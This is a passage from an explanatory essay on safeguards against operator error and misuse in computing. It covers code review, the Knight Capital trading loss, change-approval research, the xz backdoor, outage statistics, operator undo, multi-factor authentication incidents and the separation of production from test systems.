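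In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) trace what replaced inspections. Until the late 2000s, most large open-source projects reviewed changes by e-mail. A contributor sent a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove, to a mailing list. Others criticised it, and a core developer added it to the shared code once it was good enough. Some projects let trusted developers add their changes first and have them reviewed later. Peter Rigby, who studied these projects, found that their reviews had little in common with inspections beyond the belief that peers will find defects.

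Dedicated tools then gave the e-mail exchange more structure. The author submits a change, and the reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side and can start a discussion at any line. The author revises the change until the reviewer is satisfied. GitHub's version is the pull request, in which a developer copies a project, edits the copy and asks the owners to merge the edits into the original.

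These tools differ in how strictly they require a second person's approval. Google's Chromium browser project merges a change only after a reviewer has explicitly approved it. Microsoft's tool, CodeFlow, recorded who had signed off but let authors submit changes without approval. A team using CodeFlow could have excellent reviews and still have no separation of duties, because a dishonest or hurried programmer could skip review.

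Google requires review for its main body of code, but introduced it for reasons that had little to do with preventing fraud. The early employee who brought it in told Sadowski and colleagues in an interview that the main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand.

By the time of their study, more than 25,000 developers were making over 20,000 changes each working day. The researchers analysed logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016 and interviewed 12 employees. They also sent 98 engineers a survey about a change each had recently made, and 44 replied. They found a much lighter process than elsewhere, with small changes, quick exchanges and usually a single reviewer. Developers considered the process valuable, partly because they learned from it.

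That is good evidence that a very large company can have a second person read every change. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the logs record how reviews proceed but not how many outages they prevented. Most of the researchers worked at the company they studied, and they found their first interviewees among people they knew. They also excluded changes that had no reviewer, so their figures can't show how often people bypassed the rule.

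### What reviewers hope to find and what they find

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared the aims of code review at Microsoft with its results. They watched and interviewed 17 employees from 16 product teams as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44% of the managers and 44% of the programmers. But only 14% of the review comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer wording or removing unused code. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five of the 570 comments were about security. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same code.

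Fagan's 82% is the share of known errors that inspections caught, whereas Bacchelli and Bird's 14% is based on what reviewers wrote about. The two figures can't be compared, because nobody knows how many defects the reviewers missed. The 14% also doesn't reflect the value of the comments, since one that prevents an outage is worth more than fifty about formatting. Still, Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught".

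Their explanation is that reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, usually deeper. The choice of reviewer therefore matters, because a colleague who has never worked on the code may catch very few problems, even if their approval satisfies an auditor. Finding a reviewer who understands the code becomes harder when AI agents write changes faster than anyone can get to know them.

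### Knight Capital's missing second check

Code review also doesn't help if the reviewed code never reaches the machine. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares, lost over $460 million this way on August 1, 2012. The SEC, the markets regulator, described the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

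Knight was adding a feature to the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the code that counted completed shares and signaled Power Peg to stop, and nobody retested Power Peg afterward.

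From July 27 a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

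From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. To fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, but these still contained the old Power Peg code and began to misfire too.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have averted the disaster. This seems right. A colleague or a short script only had to confirm that all eight servers held the same code, which takes little judgement. Fagan's inspectors might have passed the new code, since it worked on seven servers, but they would have been more likely to object to the reused flag.

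Knight lacked other safeguards besides a second reviewer. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a recovery test and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

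### Whether more sign-off means fewer failures

DORA's *streamlining change approval* argues against responding to a loss like Knight's by requiring more approvals. DORA is a research programme on how organisations build and release software. Its 2019 survey found no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. The survey found that such approval was associated with slower delivery.

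DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier because more can go wrong at once and the cause is harder to find. People far from the work may also not understand what they are approving. *The New Change Management*, which presents the consultancy Forrester's own research, similarly reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or change failure rate, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability.

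These are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way. DORA says that organisations often add approvals after stability problems. If troubled companies are the ones that set up boards, boards will look useless in a survey even if they help a little. I don't think the research proves that a board never stops a bad change, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that another layer of approval will make a system safer.

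DORA advises teams to keep the second person and meet the separation-of-duties rule through peer review, with the approval recorded in the tool where the work happens, and to let automated tests catch what they can. It also recommends making the ordinary process fast enough for emergency changes, so that nobody has a reason to bypass it. The Knight case fits this advice, since a technician on the same team could have noticed the eighth server, unlike a committee approving the release a week earlier.

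### The xz backdoor

All these arrangements assume that the second person is honest, or at least that the two people won't conspire. In 2024 an attacker exploited this assumption by becoming the trusted person.

XZ Utils is a free set of compression programs found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it for years, largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The next year several other accounts, which investigators suspect were part of the same scheme, complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases.

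In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of xz containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran them. Most of the harmful code was in compressed test files, which look like meaningless data to a human reader. The script that activated it was in the release archives that Linux distributors downloaded, but not in the public repository where other programmers read the code. On some Linux systems, the remote login service loaded the xz library indirectly, so anyone with a particular secret key could run commands there without a valid login.

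Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor by accident. He noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to xz, and published his findings on March 29, 2024. The backdoored versions had reached test and fast-moving editions of several Linux distributions, but few of the stable editions that most servers run.

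Jia Tan could write a change, approve it and publish the release, a combination that Clark and Wilson's rule forbids. But requiring a second person's approval might not have been enough, because the reviewer would also have had to ask how someone had made an unreadable test file and compare the release archive with the repository. Release archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so one more script would not have stood out.

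The rule is also hard to apply to a project with one tired volunteer, who has no colleague to give the second approval. A review tool can count the accounts that approve a change, but it can't verify that different people control them. The accounts that pressed Collin to take on a new maintainer could just as easily have approved that maintainer's changes.

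## Operator error is measured and undo is proposed, 1985–2003

The accidents at MIT, Tymshare and Knight Capital show how authorised people and programs can break a system. A company deciding what to spend on safeguards also needs to know how often this happens compared with broken disks or faulty software. Between 1985 and 2003, researchers counted failures to measure this, and two of them built a tool that let operators undo their own errors.

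### Failures of Tandem's computers

Tandem Computers sold machines for work that could not stop. Each machine had spares for its important parts, so if a disk or processor failed, another took over. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985), who worked for Tandem, analysed 166 failures that its customers reported over seven months. The sample covered more than 2,000 systems, which together had run for over 1,300 years. Gray excluded failures of new products that still had early faults and failures of disks that had no duplicate, which left 107 failures.

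| Cause | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | Maintenance (25%), operator actions (9%), configuration (8%) |
| Software | 25% | Mostly Tandem's own programs |
| Hardware | 18% | Mostly disks and communications controllers |
| Environment | 14% | Power cuts, lost telephone lines, a fire, a flood |
| Unknown | 3% | |

Gray's shares add up to slightly more than 100%, and he had reasons to doubt them. He estimated from interviews with customers that they had reported only about half of all failures. He suspected that the unreported failures included operator errors, because someone who has brought down a system is less likely to tell the manufacturer. That would make 42% too low. But he also blamed maintenance whenever a system failed while someone was servicing it, usually on circumstantial evidence, which could make the figure too high.

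Gray was amazed by how rarely administrators made critical mistakes. He counted 41, or about one per system every 31 years. Human error stood out because spare components handled hardware faults so well but could not protect against mistakes such as a technician unplugging the working disk. Gray calculated that the systems had suffered about 50,000 hardware faults, and fewer than one in a thousand had interrupted service.

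He concluded that "We can't hope for better people" and that the only hope was to give people less to do. Systems should configure themselves and need little maintenance, and their prompts to operators should be simple, consistent and tolerant of wrong answers. Tandem's newest disks, for example, needed no special training to install and no scheduled maintenance. But leaving a system alone can also lead to outages. Another Tandem study had found that many of them came from known bugs whose fixes nobody had installed.

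Gray also recommended keeping a copy of the data at a distant site under different administrators. He thought this would protect against most software faults and all other failures. But he counted only system outages, not data lost when someone deleted it by mistake, and a replica would copy that deletion.

### Failures of three internet services

By 2003, large websites also had to run day and night. In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied three of them, whose owners allowed access on condition of anonymity.

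| Service | Period | Failures that users could notice | Largest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, a portal with e-mail and newsgroups | 12 months | 61 | Operator error |
| Content, which hosted files for customers | 3 months | 56 | Operator error |
| ReadMostly, whose users mainly read data | 6 months | 21 | Network problems (76%) |

The researchers had hoped to take their statistics directly from the services' problem-report databases, but staff had often filled in the forms wrongly, giving a cause that contradicted their own account of the failure. The researchers therefore read each account and assigned the failure to the first component that went wrong, treating the operator as a component. They left out security incidents such as break-ins because the three services recorded them inconsistently.

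At Online and Content, hardware and software faults outnumbered operator errors, but spare equipment usually hid those faults from users. It hid operator errors much less often, which Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute to operators working on configuration files that affect all or much of a service. At all three services, more than half of the operator errors that users noticed were configuration mistakes. Most happened during routine changes, such as adding hardware or upgrading software, and only a few happened while someone was fixing another problem.

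Operator errors also often took significantly longer to repair than other failures. The comparison needs care because repair time depends partly on how urgent the staff think a problem is, and the researchers measured it only from when someone noticed the problem. For example, an operator at Online accidentally shut down three of the six servers for one group of users. Nobody could switch them back on remotely, so someone had to travel to the building, and for 37 minutes those users got half the normal performance from some services. Cloudflare's staff had a similar problem in 2025, when the tool for restoring their storage gateway depended on the gateway itself.

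The researchers judged in hindsight which countermeasures might have helped with 40 of Online's failures. Testing the live service, for instance by sending an e-mail and checking that it arrived, would have helped in 26 cases. Better detection and reporting of faults would have shortened more than 10, and more redundancy would have helped in 9. The researchers also saw promise in programs that check configuration files against known rules. Online already used some testing, monitoring and redundancy, so these numbers estimate the benefit of adding more. The researchers did not assess narrower permissions or review by a second person, so the study offers no evidence about either.

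The percentages at Online and Content were very close to Gray's, but operator error is not always the leading cause. Oppenheimer and colleagues report that Gray's later study, of failures in 1989, attributed 55% to software and only 15% to operations. The share also depends on whether a study counts incidents or customer time lost. In a study of the American telephone network, human error caused more than half of the incidents but only about 30% of the customer minutes lost. Operator error is clearly a major cause of outages, but its share varies too much to put much weight on any single percentage.

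### The estimate that errors cause 65% of losses

A wrong entry can cost money without causing an outage. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* (1995) begins its discussion of threats with errors and omissions, which it attributes to data-entry clerks, users, operators and programmers. NIST cites a long-running survey by Robert Courtney, a security consultant, in which errors and omissions made up 65% of computer-related losses. Dishonest employees accounted for 13%, disgruntled employees for 6%, and outsiders, including viruses and spies, for less than 3%. Water damage and failures of power and other supporting services made up the rest.

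This estimate is much weaker than the counts of outages. NIST cites the *1991 Annual Report* (1992) of the National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, a government panel on which Courtney sat until his term expired in 1991. The report bases the split on 1,347 incidents over three years, but these exclude errors and omissions, and the data on errors came from a separate set of 442 organisations. The 65% therefore depends on combining two datasets, and the report doesn't explain how the investigators chose the organisations.

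The board defended the percentages mainly on the grounds that they had barely changed in thirteen years. But one would expect the same stability if the investigators had repeated the same errors of method throughout. The stability is also a little surprising because the figures are based on cost, and a single disaster can cost more than thousands of small incidents. The board itself mentions a fire at a telephone exchange that cost customers over $500 million.

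NIST warned that nobody can estimate such losses precisely, because victims never discover many of them and conceal others. The 65% would not be the share of losses due to operators even if it were exact, because it includes clerks' typing errors.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists divide human error into slips and mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but carries out the wrong one, as when maintenance workers in Gray's records typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong.

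Oppenheimer and colleagues describe a mistake at Online, where an operator set up a mail server without the program that looks up user names, not realising that the server needed it. The server also handled messages that users posted to some newsgroups. Because it could no longer verify the senders, it silently discarded their messages, and the fault went unnoticed until users saw that posts were missing.

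The difference matters because a person who makes a slip still knows the right action. If the screen shows that module 2 is about to stop, a technician who meant module 1 can see the error. The operator at Online would not have caught his error by rereading his configuration, because it was exactly what he wanted. The following comparison is inferred from the definitions, not measured.

| Control | Against a slip | Against a mistake |
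|---|---|---|
| An "are you sure?" prompt | Works if the operator stops to read it | Rarely works, because the operator is sure |
| A prompt that names the target | Works if the operator reads it | Works only if the name contradicts the false belief |
| Review by a second person | Catches slips in the written change, but not those made later at the keyboard | Works if the reviewer knows the system better |
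| Automatic check of a configuration | Works if someone has written the rule | Works if someone has written the rule |
| Narrow credential | Works if the action is out of scope | Works if the action is out of scope |
| Backup or undo | Repairs the damage, usually soon | Repairs the damage, but often late |

The last row differs because people tend to notice a slip quickly, when the result isn't what they expected. After a mistake, everything seems to have gone to plan, so the damage can grow for hours or days.

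Oppenheimer and colleagues lost some of their own material to a mistake. One of the services kept its database of problem reports on one machine, with a nightly copy on a second machine and a backup on tape. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half because of a configuration problem, which the staff considered minor since they still had the nightly copy. Then the first machine's disk failed. Later that evening, before anyone had noticed the failure, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine, destroying the last copy. A prompt naming the machine would not have stopped him, because he meant to wipe it and did not know that the other copy was gone.

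### Rewind, repair, replay

Gray wanted fewer opportunities for error. A group at Berkeley and Stanford took a different approach, called recovery-oriented computing, which assumes that hardware, software and people will all fail and concentrates on recovering quickly. The case for it follows from the standard formula for availability, the share of time a system works:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

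Gray's example is a conventional system that fails every two weeks and takes 90 minutes to recover. It works for 336 hours and is down for 1.5, so its availability is 99.6%. Either making failures ten times rarer or cutting recovery to nine minutes would raise availability to 99.96%. If people can't become ten times more careful, faster recovery may be the easier way to reach that figure.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, pointed out that word processors had an undo command while the people running whole systems had nothing like it. They built one for a mail server. Suppose that at 10:00 an operator installs a spam filter with a bad rule, and the filter starts discarding customers' invoices. She finds out at 14:00. Restoring last night's backup would remove the filter, but also all the mail that has arrived since. With Brown and Patterson's system she takes these steps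 instead:

1. Rewind. She returns the entire machine, including the operating system, the mail program and all mailboxes, to its state just before 10:00.
2. Repair. She corrects the rule. She may change anything else as well, and could even replace the mail program.
3. Replay. The system puts everything that users and senders did between 10:00 and 14:00 through the repaired server, and the invoices arrive.

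The system uses snapshots of the storage to rewind. To replay, it uses a program between the server and the outside world that records each request before the server handles it, so the record includes mail that the faulty filter threw away. The program records what the user wanted, such as "delete this message", rather than the resulting changes on the disk, because replaying those changes would copy the damage back over the repair.

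### Messages that users have already read

Replay causes trouble when it changes something a person has already seen. Suppose Ben read an advertisement at 11:00, and the corrected filter now blocks it. After the replay, the advertisement is gone from his mailbox. An invoice that first appears during replay causes no difficulty, because the mailbox's owner never saw the earlier version of events.

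Brown and Patterson's system keeps a compact fingerprint of what each user saw and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message is missing or altered, the system adds an apology and explanation to the user's mailbox. It ignores changes in the order of messages, which mail programs usually hide.

A decision based on the old text is harder to handle. Suppose the faulty filter had cut an important paragraph out of a message, and Ana deleted the message because what remained looked worthless. The system can't determine what she would have done with the full text, so it cancels the deletion, tells her, and lets her decide.

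People outside the company also see the effects of a fault. If a misconfigured server rejects a message and tells the sender, the sender may telephone instead. Delivering the message hours later could then cause confusion, so the system does not deliver it. To make these cases rarer, the system waits, typically for four hours, before sending a final rejection, and meanwhile tells the sender that it will keep trying. If the operator fixes the fault within that time, the mail goes through.

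In tests with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because the researchers had to work around a limit of their storage equipment. Replay ran at about 8.8 requests per second, compared with 6.7 arriving at peak, so four hours of peak traffic would take about three hours to replay. Meanwhile, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new mail had to wait. Brown and Patterson thought better handling of connections would speed up replay considerably. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) evaluated the tool with human participants and found that it made the service more dependable, though parts of its behaviour needed improvement.

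### Why only parts of undo survived

Full undo did not become a standard tool for operators, probably because of its design, although the idea has returned with AI agents. Someone has to define, for each kind of service, what users can request and which changes to the past are unacceptable. For e-mail this took thirteen request types and about two months of one person's work, but e-mail has simple, standard protocols. The prototype also rewound the whole service even if the error affected only a few users, and it put one more program that could fail in front of every request.

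E-mail is also unusually well suited to undo, because people accept that messages may arrive late or out of order. But if an operator's error led an online shop to sell a €100 lamp for €10 all morning, replaying the orders at the right price would charge customers ten times what they agreed to pay, and some of the lamps might already be in the post. Brown and Patterson acknowledged a similar limit for e-mail when they chose not to try to unsend messages.

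The separate parts of operator undo have been adopted more widely than the whole. Storage systems and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) offer snapshots, so rewinding is routine. Many databases can restore a backup and then replay their log of changes up to a chosen moment. Gray described this method in 1985, before operator undo was proposed. The delayed rejection of mail resembles the soft delete that cloud providers now use.

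These parts work well when someone notices an error at once. The hypothetical company whose engineer deleted the database at 18:00 could restore it to 17:59 and lose a minute of work instead of 18 hours. They work less well when a mistake stays hidden. If an engineer had started corrupting customer records at 10:00 and nobody noticed until 18:00, restoring to 9:59 would throw away eight hours of good orders, while restoring to 17:59 would bring back the corruption. To keep the orders without the corruption, the company would need replay through a repaired system, or its staff would have to sort the good changes from the bad ones by hand.

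## A second login factor, 1986–2024

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) protects against stolen and guessed passwords. Unlike undo and backups, which repair the damage from an operator's error, it does not address slips by the rightful user. But it can prevent harm from one kind of staff error, when an attacker tricks an employee into giving away a password.

### Codes that change every minute

Anyone who copies a fixed password can use it until somebody changes it. Weiss's patent application *Method and apparatus for positively identifying an individual*, filed in November 1984, proposed a computer the size of a credit card that would display a new code at regular intervals. The card and the computer guarding the system would each calculate the code from a secret number and the time, and the user would get in if the results matched. Weiss's company, Security Dynamics, sold the card as SecurID.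 *Initial Cryptanalysis of the RSA SecurID Algorithm* (Mudge and Kingpin, 2001) dates the company's start to 1986.

The company asked the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest to evaluate the card, whose number changed every 60 seconds. Rivest (1987), *Evaluation of SecurID Approach to User Identification*, assumes a wiretapper who records codes on their way to the computer. Rivest tried to predict future codes from past ones and failed, though he warned that his examination had been short. He also described adding a memorised PIN to the code, digit by digit without carrying, so that a thief would need both the card and the PIN. If the card shows 5938 and the PIN is 2714, the user types 7642.

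Rivest concluded that producing the current number was "a sound guarantee" that the person logging in had the card. The guarantee holds against a wiretapper who tries an old code the next day, but not against someone who passes a code on within the minute.

Mudge and Kingpin later found a different weakness. The algorithm used only about 4.2 million distinct values for the time, so anyone who extracted a card's secret could generate its whole cycle of codes in minutes. They didn't think this made the product useless, since an attacker still had to extract the secret first.

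### Working out a time-based code

Security Dynamics kept its algorithm secret. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, published an open method that any phone app could use. The app and the server share a secret key K and calculate:

T = (current time − T0) / X, rounded down

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

Time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. T0 is the starting point, normally 0, and X is the length of a step, normally 30 seconds, so T counts the half-minutes that have passed. HMAC-SHA-1 scrambles the key and T into 20 bytes, from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. Truncate turns those bytes into a short number.

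M'Raihi and colleagues include test values so that programmers can check their work. One uses the key "12345678901234567890" and a time of 59 seconds:

1. 59 / 30, rounded down, gives T = 1.
2. HMAC-SHA-1 gives 20 bytes, which in hexadecimal are 75 a4 8a 19 d4 cb e1 00 64 4e 8a c1 39 7e ea 74 7a 2d 33 ab.
3. The last digit, b, stands for 11. Skipping 11 bytes and taking the next four gives c1 39 7e ea.
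4. Setting the first bit to zero changes this to 41 39 7e ea, which is 1,094,287,082 in decimal.
5. The last eight digits are the code, 94287082, as in the published table. Most apps show only six digits, which here would be 287082.

In another pair of test values, the code changes from 07081804 at 1,111,111,109 seconds to 14050471 two seconds later. Because typing and transmission take time, M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that servers accept a code for at most one extra step. A code can then work for up to about a minute. The server must also refuse a code that someone has already used, but this doesn't help if the thief uses it first.

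Some companies send the code by text message instead, which adds another risk. Thieves can trick a mobile provider into moving the victim's number to their own phone (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018).

### Why a fake page can relay a code but not a signature

A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into the computer. When Ana registers one with a website, the device creates a pair of linked numbers for that site's address. It keeps the secret number and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. Ana touches the device, which signs the challenge with the secret number, and the site checks the signature with the public number.

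Now suppose that a text message leads Ana to a fake copy of her company's login page.

| Step | Login with a code | Login with a hardware key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana types her password into the fake page | The same |
| 2 | The attacker enters it on the real site | The same |
| 3 | The real site asks for a code, so the fake page asks Ana for one | The real site sends a challenge, and the fake page passes it to Ana's browser |
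| 4 | Ana types in the code from her phone | The browser supplies the address of the page she is on, which is the fake one |
| 5 | The attacker enters the code before it expires and gets in | The device has no secret number for that address, so the attacker gets no usable signature |

The code is a number that doesn't show where Ana typed it, whereas the signature depends on the page's address. The browser supplies that address, so the page can't falsify it. Even if the device signed something for the fake address, the real site would reject it. The attack therefore fails even if Ana is completely fooled and touches the device when the page prompts her to.

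This protection covers only the login. Malicious software on Ana's computer can still act after she has logged in. If the company lets people who have lost their device log in with a text message, an attacker can try that method too.

### Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022

In mid-July 2022, attackers sent hundreds of text messages to current and former employees of Twilio, whose software sends messages for other businesses. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the messages appeared to come from Twilio's IT department and linked to fake pages for Okta, the service its staff used to log in. Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to get into internal administrative tools. Through those tools, they accessed the data of 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. They also got into the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes, and registered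 extra devices on those accounts.

On July 20 at least 76 Cloudflare employees received similar messages in less than a minute. Cloudflare (2022) reports that the attacker had registered the fake address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for the company's monitoring to notice it. The fake page immediately sent each password to the attacker through a messaging app, then asked for a time-based code. Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried to use these passwords but couldn't log in, because Cloudflare required a hardware key for every application.

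Employees at both companies made the same mistake, with very different consequences. A comparison of two companies is limited evidence, and Cloudflare has an interest in the story because it sells some of the security products it credits. It also reacted quickly, blocking the fake address on company devices within minutes of the first report. But its logs contain login attempts with a correct password and no valid second factor, which is direct evidence that the keys stopped the attacker. Twilio afterwards gave hardware keys to all its employees.

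Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees, because it wants people to report such mistakes. Staff had begun reporting the messages within about a minute, and a company that punished such mistakes might have learned about the attack much later.

### How much MFA reduces break-ins

Google has the best-known record with hardware keys. It began requiring them for all employees in early 2017, replacing codes from a phone app. In July 2018, when it had more than 85,000 employees, Google told KrebsOnSecurity that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the change. That is impressive for such an attractive target, but Google did not say how many takeovers it had suffered when employees used codes, so outsiders cannot calculate how many the keys prevented. The count also leaves out any takeovers Google did not detect.

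*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) gives better numbers for ordinary business accounts. It studied users of Microsoft's login service for organisations between April and September 2022. Microsoft can't simply count break-ins, because many victims change their password without reporting the incident. So specialists examined a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers scaled up the results with a method that epidemiologists use to estimate drug use and other underreported behaviour.

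| | Break-ins the specialists confirmed | Estimated break-ins among all accounts | Estimated share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%. Meyer and colleagues also say that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but that figure is less informative because about 99% of accounts without MFA did too.

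The comparison isn't a controlled trial, and organisations that turn on MFA probably take other precautions, which would account for some of the difference. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes one of the login apps they tested. Still, the gap is so large that other precautions are unlikely to explain most of it.

Meyer and colleagues also looked at 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had certainly tried. The second factor stopped 98.56% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, compared with 0.99% for codes from Microsoft's app and 0.97% for its approval notifications. The study gives no separate figure for hardware keys.

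A rate like this depends on how hard the attackers try. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. Operators with access to production are obvious targets, so the average over millions of office accounts probably overstates how well codes protect them.

### Push approvals and the Uber breach

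With push approval, the user doesn't have to type a code. After the user enters the password, the server sends a notification to their phone, and they tap a button to allow the login. But anyone who has the password can trigger the notification as often as they like.

In September 2022 an attacker repeatedly tried to log in to the account of an Uber contractor. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password from criminals after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. Each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which blocked the attacker until the contractor eventually accepted one.

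From there the attacker reached several other employees' accounts, which gave him elevated permissions on a number of internal tools. He posted a company-wide message on Slack, Uber's chat service, and downloaded some internal messages and invoice information. Uber had found no sign that he reached production or the databases of sensitive user data, but it was still investigating at the time of its statement.

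People call this approval fatigue, although Uber doesn't say why the contractor gave in. Repetition helps the attacker even if the user never gets tired. If, hypothetically, a user wrongly accepts one request in a hundred, the chance that at least one of 100 independent requests succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real users may accept more often, because accepting stops the requests. People who supervise AI agents can also tire of permission prompts.

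One remedy for the fatigue problem is number matching, which Microsoft made compulsory for notifications in its app in May 2023. The login screen shows a number, and the user has to type it into the phone. The Uber contractor could not have approved the attacker's login with a careless tap, because the number would have been on the attacker's screen. Number matching does not solve the relay problem, though, because a fake login page can show the user the number from the real one.

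### A second factor as a deliberate pause

All the uses so far check whether the right person is logging in. A system can also ask for a second factor after login, just before a dangerous action. This use addresses honest mistakes, because fetching a device and typing a code gives the user time to reconsider.

Since February 2010, Amazon's S3, a service that stores files in containers called buckets, has offered a way to recover files that customers accidentally overwrite or delete (AWS, *Versioning Feature for Amazon S3 Now Available*, 2010). Barr explains in *New Feature* that with versioning on, a bucket keeps every old version of a file. An ordinary delete command only hides the file, which makes it a soft delete without a time limit. To erase a version permanently, its owner has to name that version in the command.

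An optional setting called MFA Delete protects this last step. When it is on, permanently deleting a version requires the account's credentials, the serial number of a login device and the six-digit code the device currently shows. Changing the versioning setting requires the same, since otherwise someone could get around the protection by turning versioning off. AWS's *Configuring MFA delete* describes the code as "an extra layer of friction" that helps prevent accidental deletion, and as protection if someone steals the credentials.

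If the company from the worked example keeps its nightly backups in such a bucket, an engineer who deletes them by mistake only hides them, and a colleague can restore them. A thief with her password can't erase them either. Unlike before, the company has a backup that the engineer's own credential can't destroy.

I doubt that the pause is the main protection here. AWS's *How do I turn on MFA delete for my Amazon S3 bucket?* explains that only the root user, the account owner's login, can permanently delete versions once MFA Delete is on. Everyone else loses that permission, which is least privilege rather than friction. Removing one old version then requires a login with power over everything else in the account, as with root on Unix. MFA Delete also doesn't work with S3's rules for automatic deletion, so old versions pile up and the company pays to store them.

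Like a confirmation prompt, the pause should help more with slips than with mistakes. The login device doesn't show which bucket the operator is about to change. AWS gives no figures on how many accidental deletions the code has prevented.

Repeated login before sensitive actions is a milder version of the same idea. Google's spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that employees might have to use their security key again, depending on the sensitivity of the application and the risk at that moment. GitHub asks users to confirm their identity again before certain actions, then doesn't ask for another two hours, an arrangement it calls "sudo mode" after the Unix program. Both practices mainly protect against someone else using an open session. They slow down the first dangerous action, but GitHub's users can take a second one within the two hours without a pause. Asking every time would close that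 gap, but entering codes would soon become a habit, as typing "sudo" does. The pause is therefore most useful before actions that are rare and can't be undone.

### Compulsory MFA for administrators

For decades, each company decided for itself whether its administrators needed a second factor. The payment-card standard PCI DSS required one from February 2018 for administrators who reach card-data systems over a network, and from March 2025 for everyone else who enters those systems. In January 2022 the White House budget office went further on the type of factor, telling US federal agencies to move their staff to logins that resist phishing, which excludes text messages, app codes and push approvals.

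Cloud providers then began to require MFA of their customers. In May 2024 AWS started requiring it for the root user of the account that manages an organisation's other accounts, and by June 2025 the requirement covered root users of every type of account. In October 2024 Microsoft began requiring MFA for anyone who manages resources through the website of Azure, its cloud service, and a year later it began extending the rule to command-line tools.

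Microsoft's rule applies to people's accounts but not to the identities that Azure provides for programs. A script that runs unattended can't tap a hardware key, so it usually authenticates with a stored secret alone. It is not obvious what a second factor could mean for an AI agent that logs in the same way.

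## Keeping production apart from development and test, 1995–2021

An engineer who has logged in with a password and a hardware key can still run a command on the wrong system. To make that harder, companies keep production apart from the systems where programmers write and test code. Security standards have recommended this since 1995, but the practice conflicted with a newer way of working in which the people who write the software also run it.

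### The layers of separation

A company can separate its systems at several layers, and it may do so at some but not others. The breaches in this table are invented.

| Layer | What separation means | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Test programs run on different computers from the live service | A trial run fills the disk of a shared server, and the online shop stops taking orders |
| Networks | A firewall stops test machines from connecting to live ones | A test program reaches the live mail server and sends 5,000 customers a dummy invoice |
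| Accounts | Engineers use different logins for test work and live work | An engineer with one login for both types a delete command in the wrong window |
| Data | The test database contains made-up customers | A programmer copies the real customer list to a test system, and a thief steals it there |
| Credentials | Test programs never hold production passwords or keys | A test script with the production password empties the live database |

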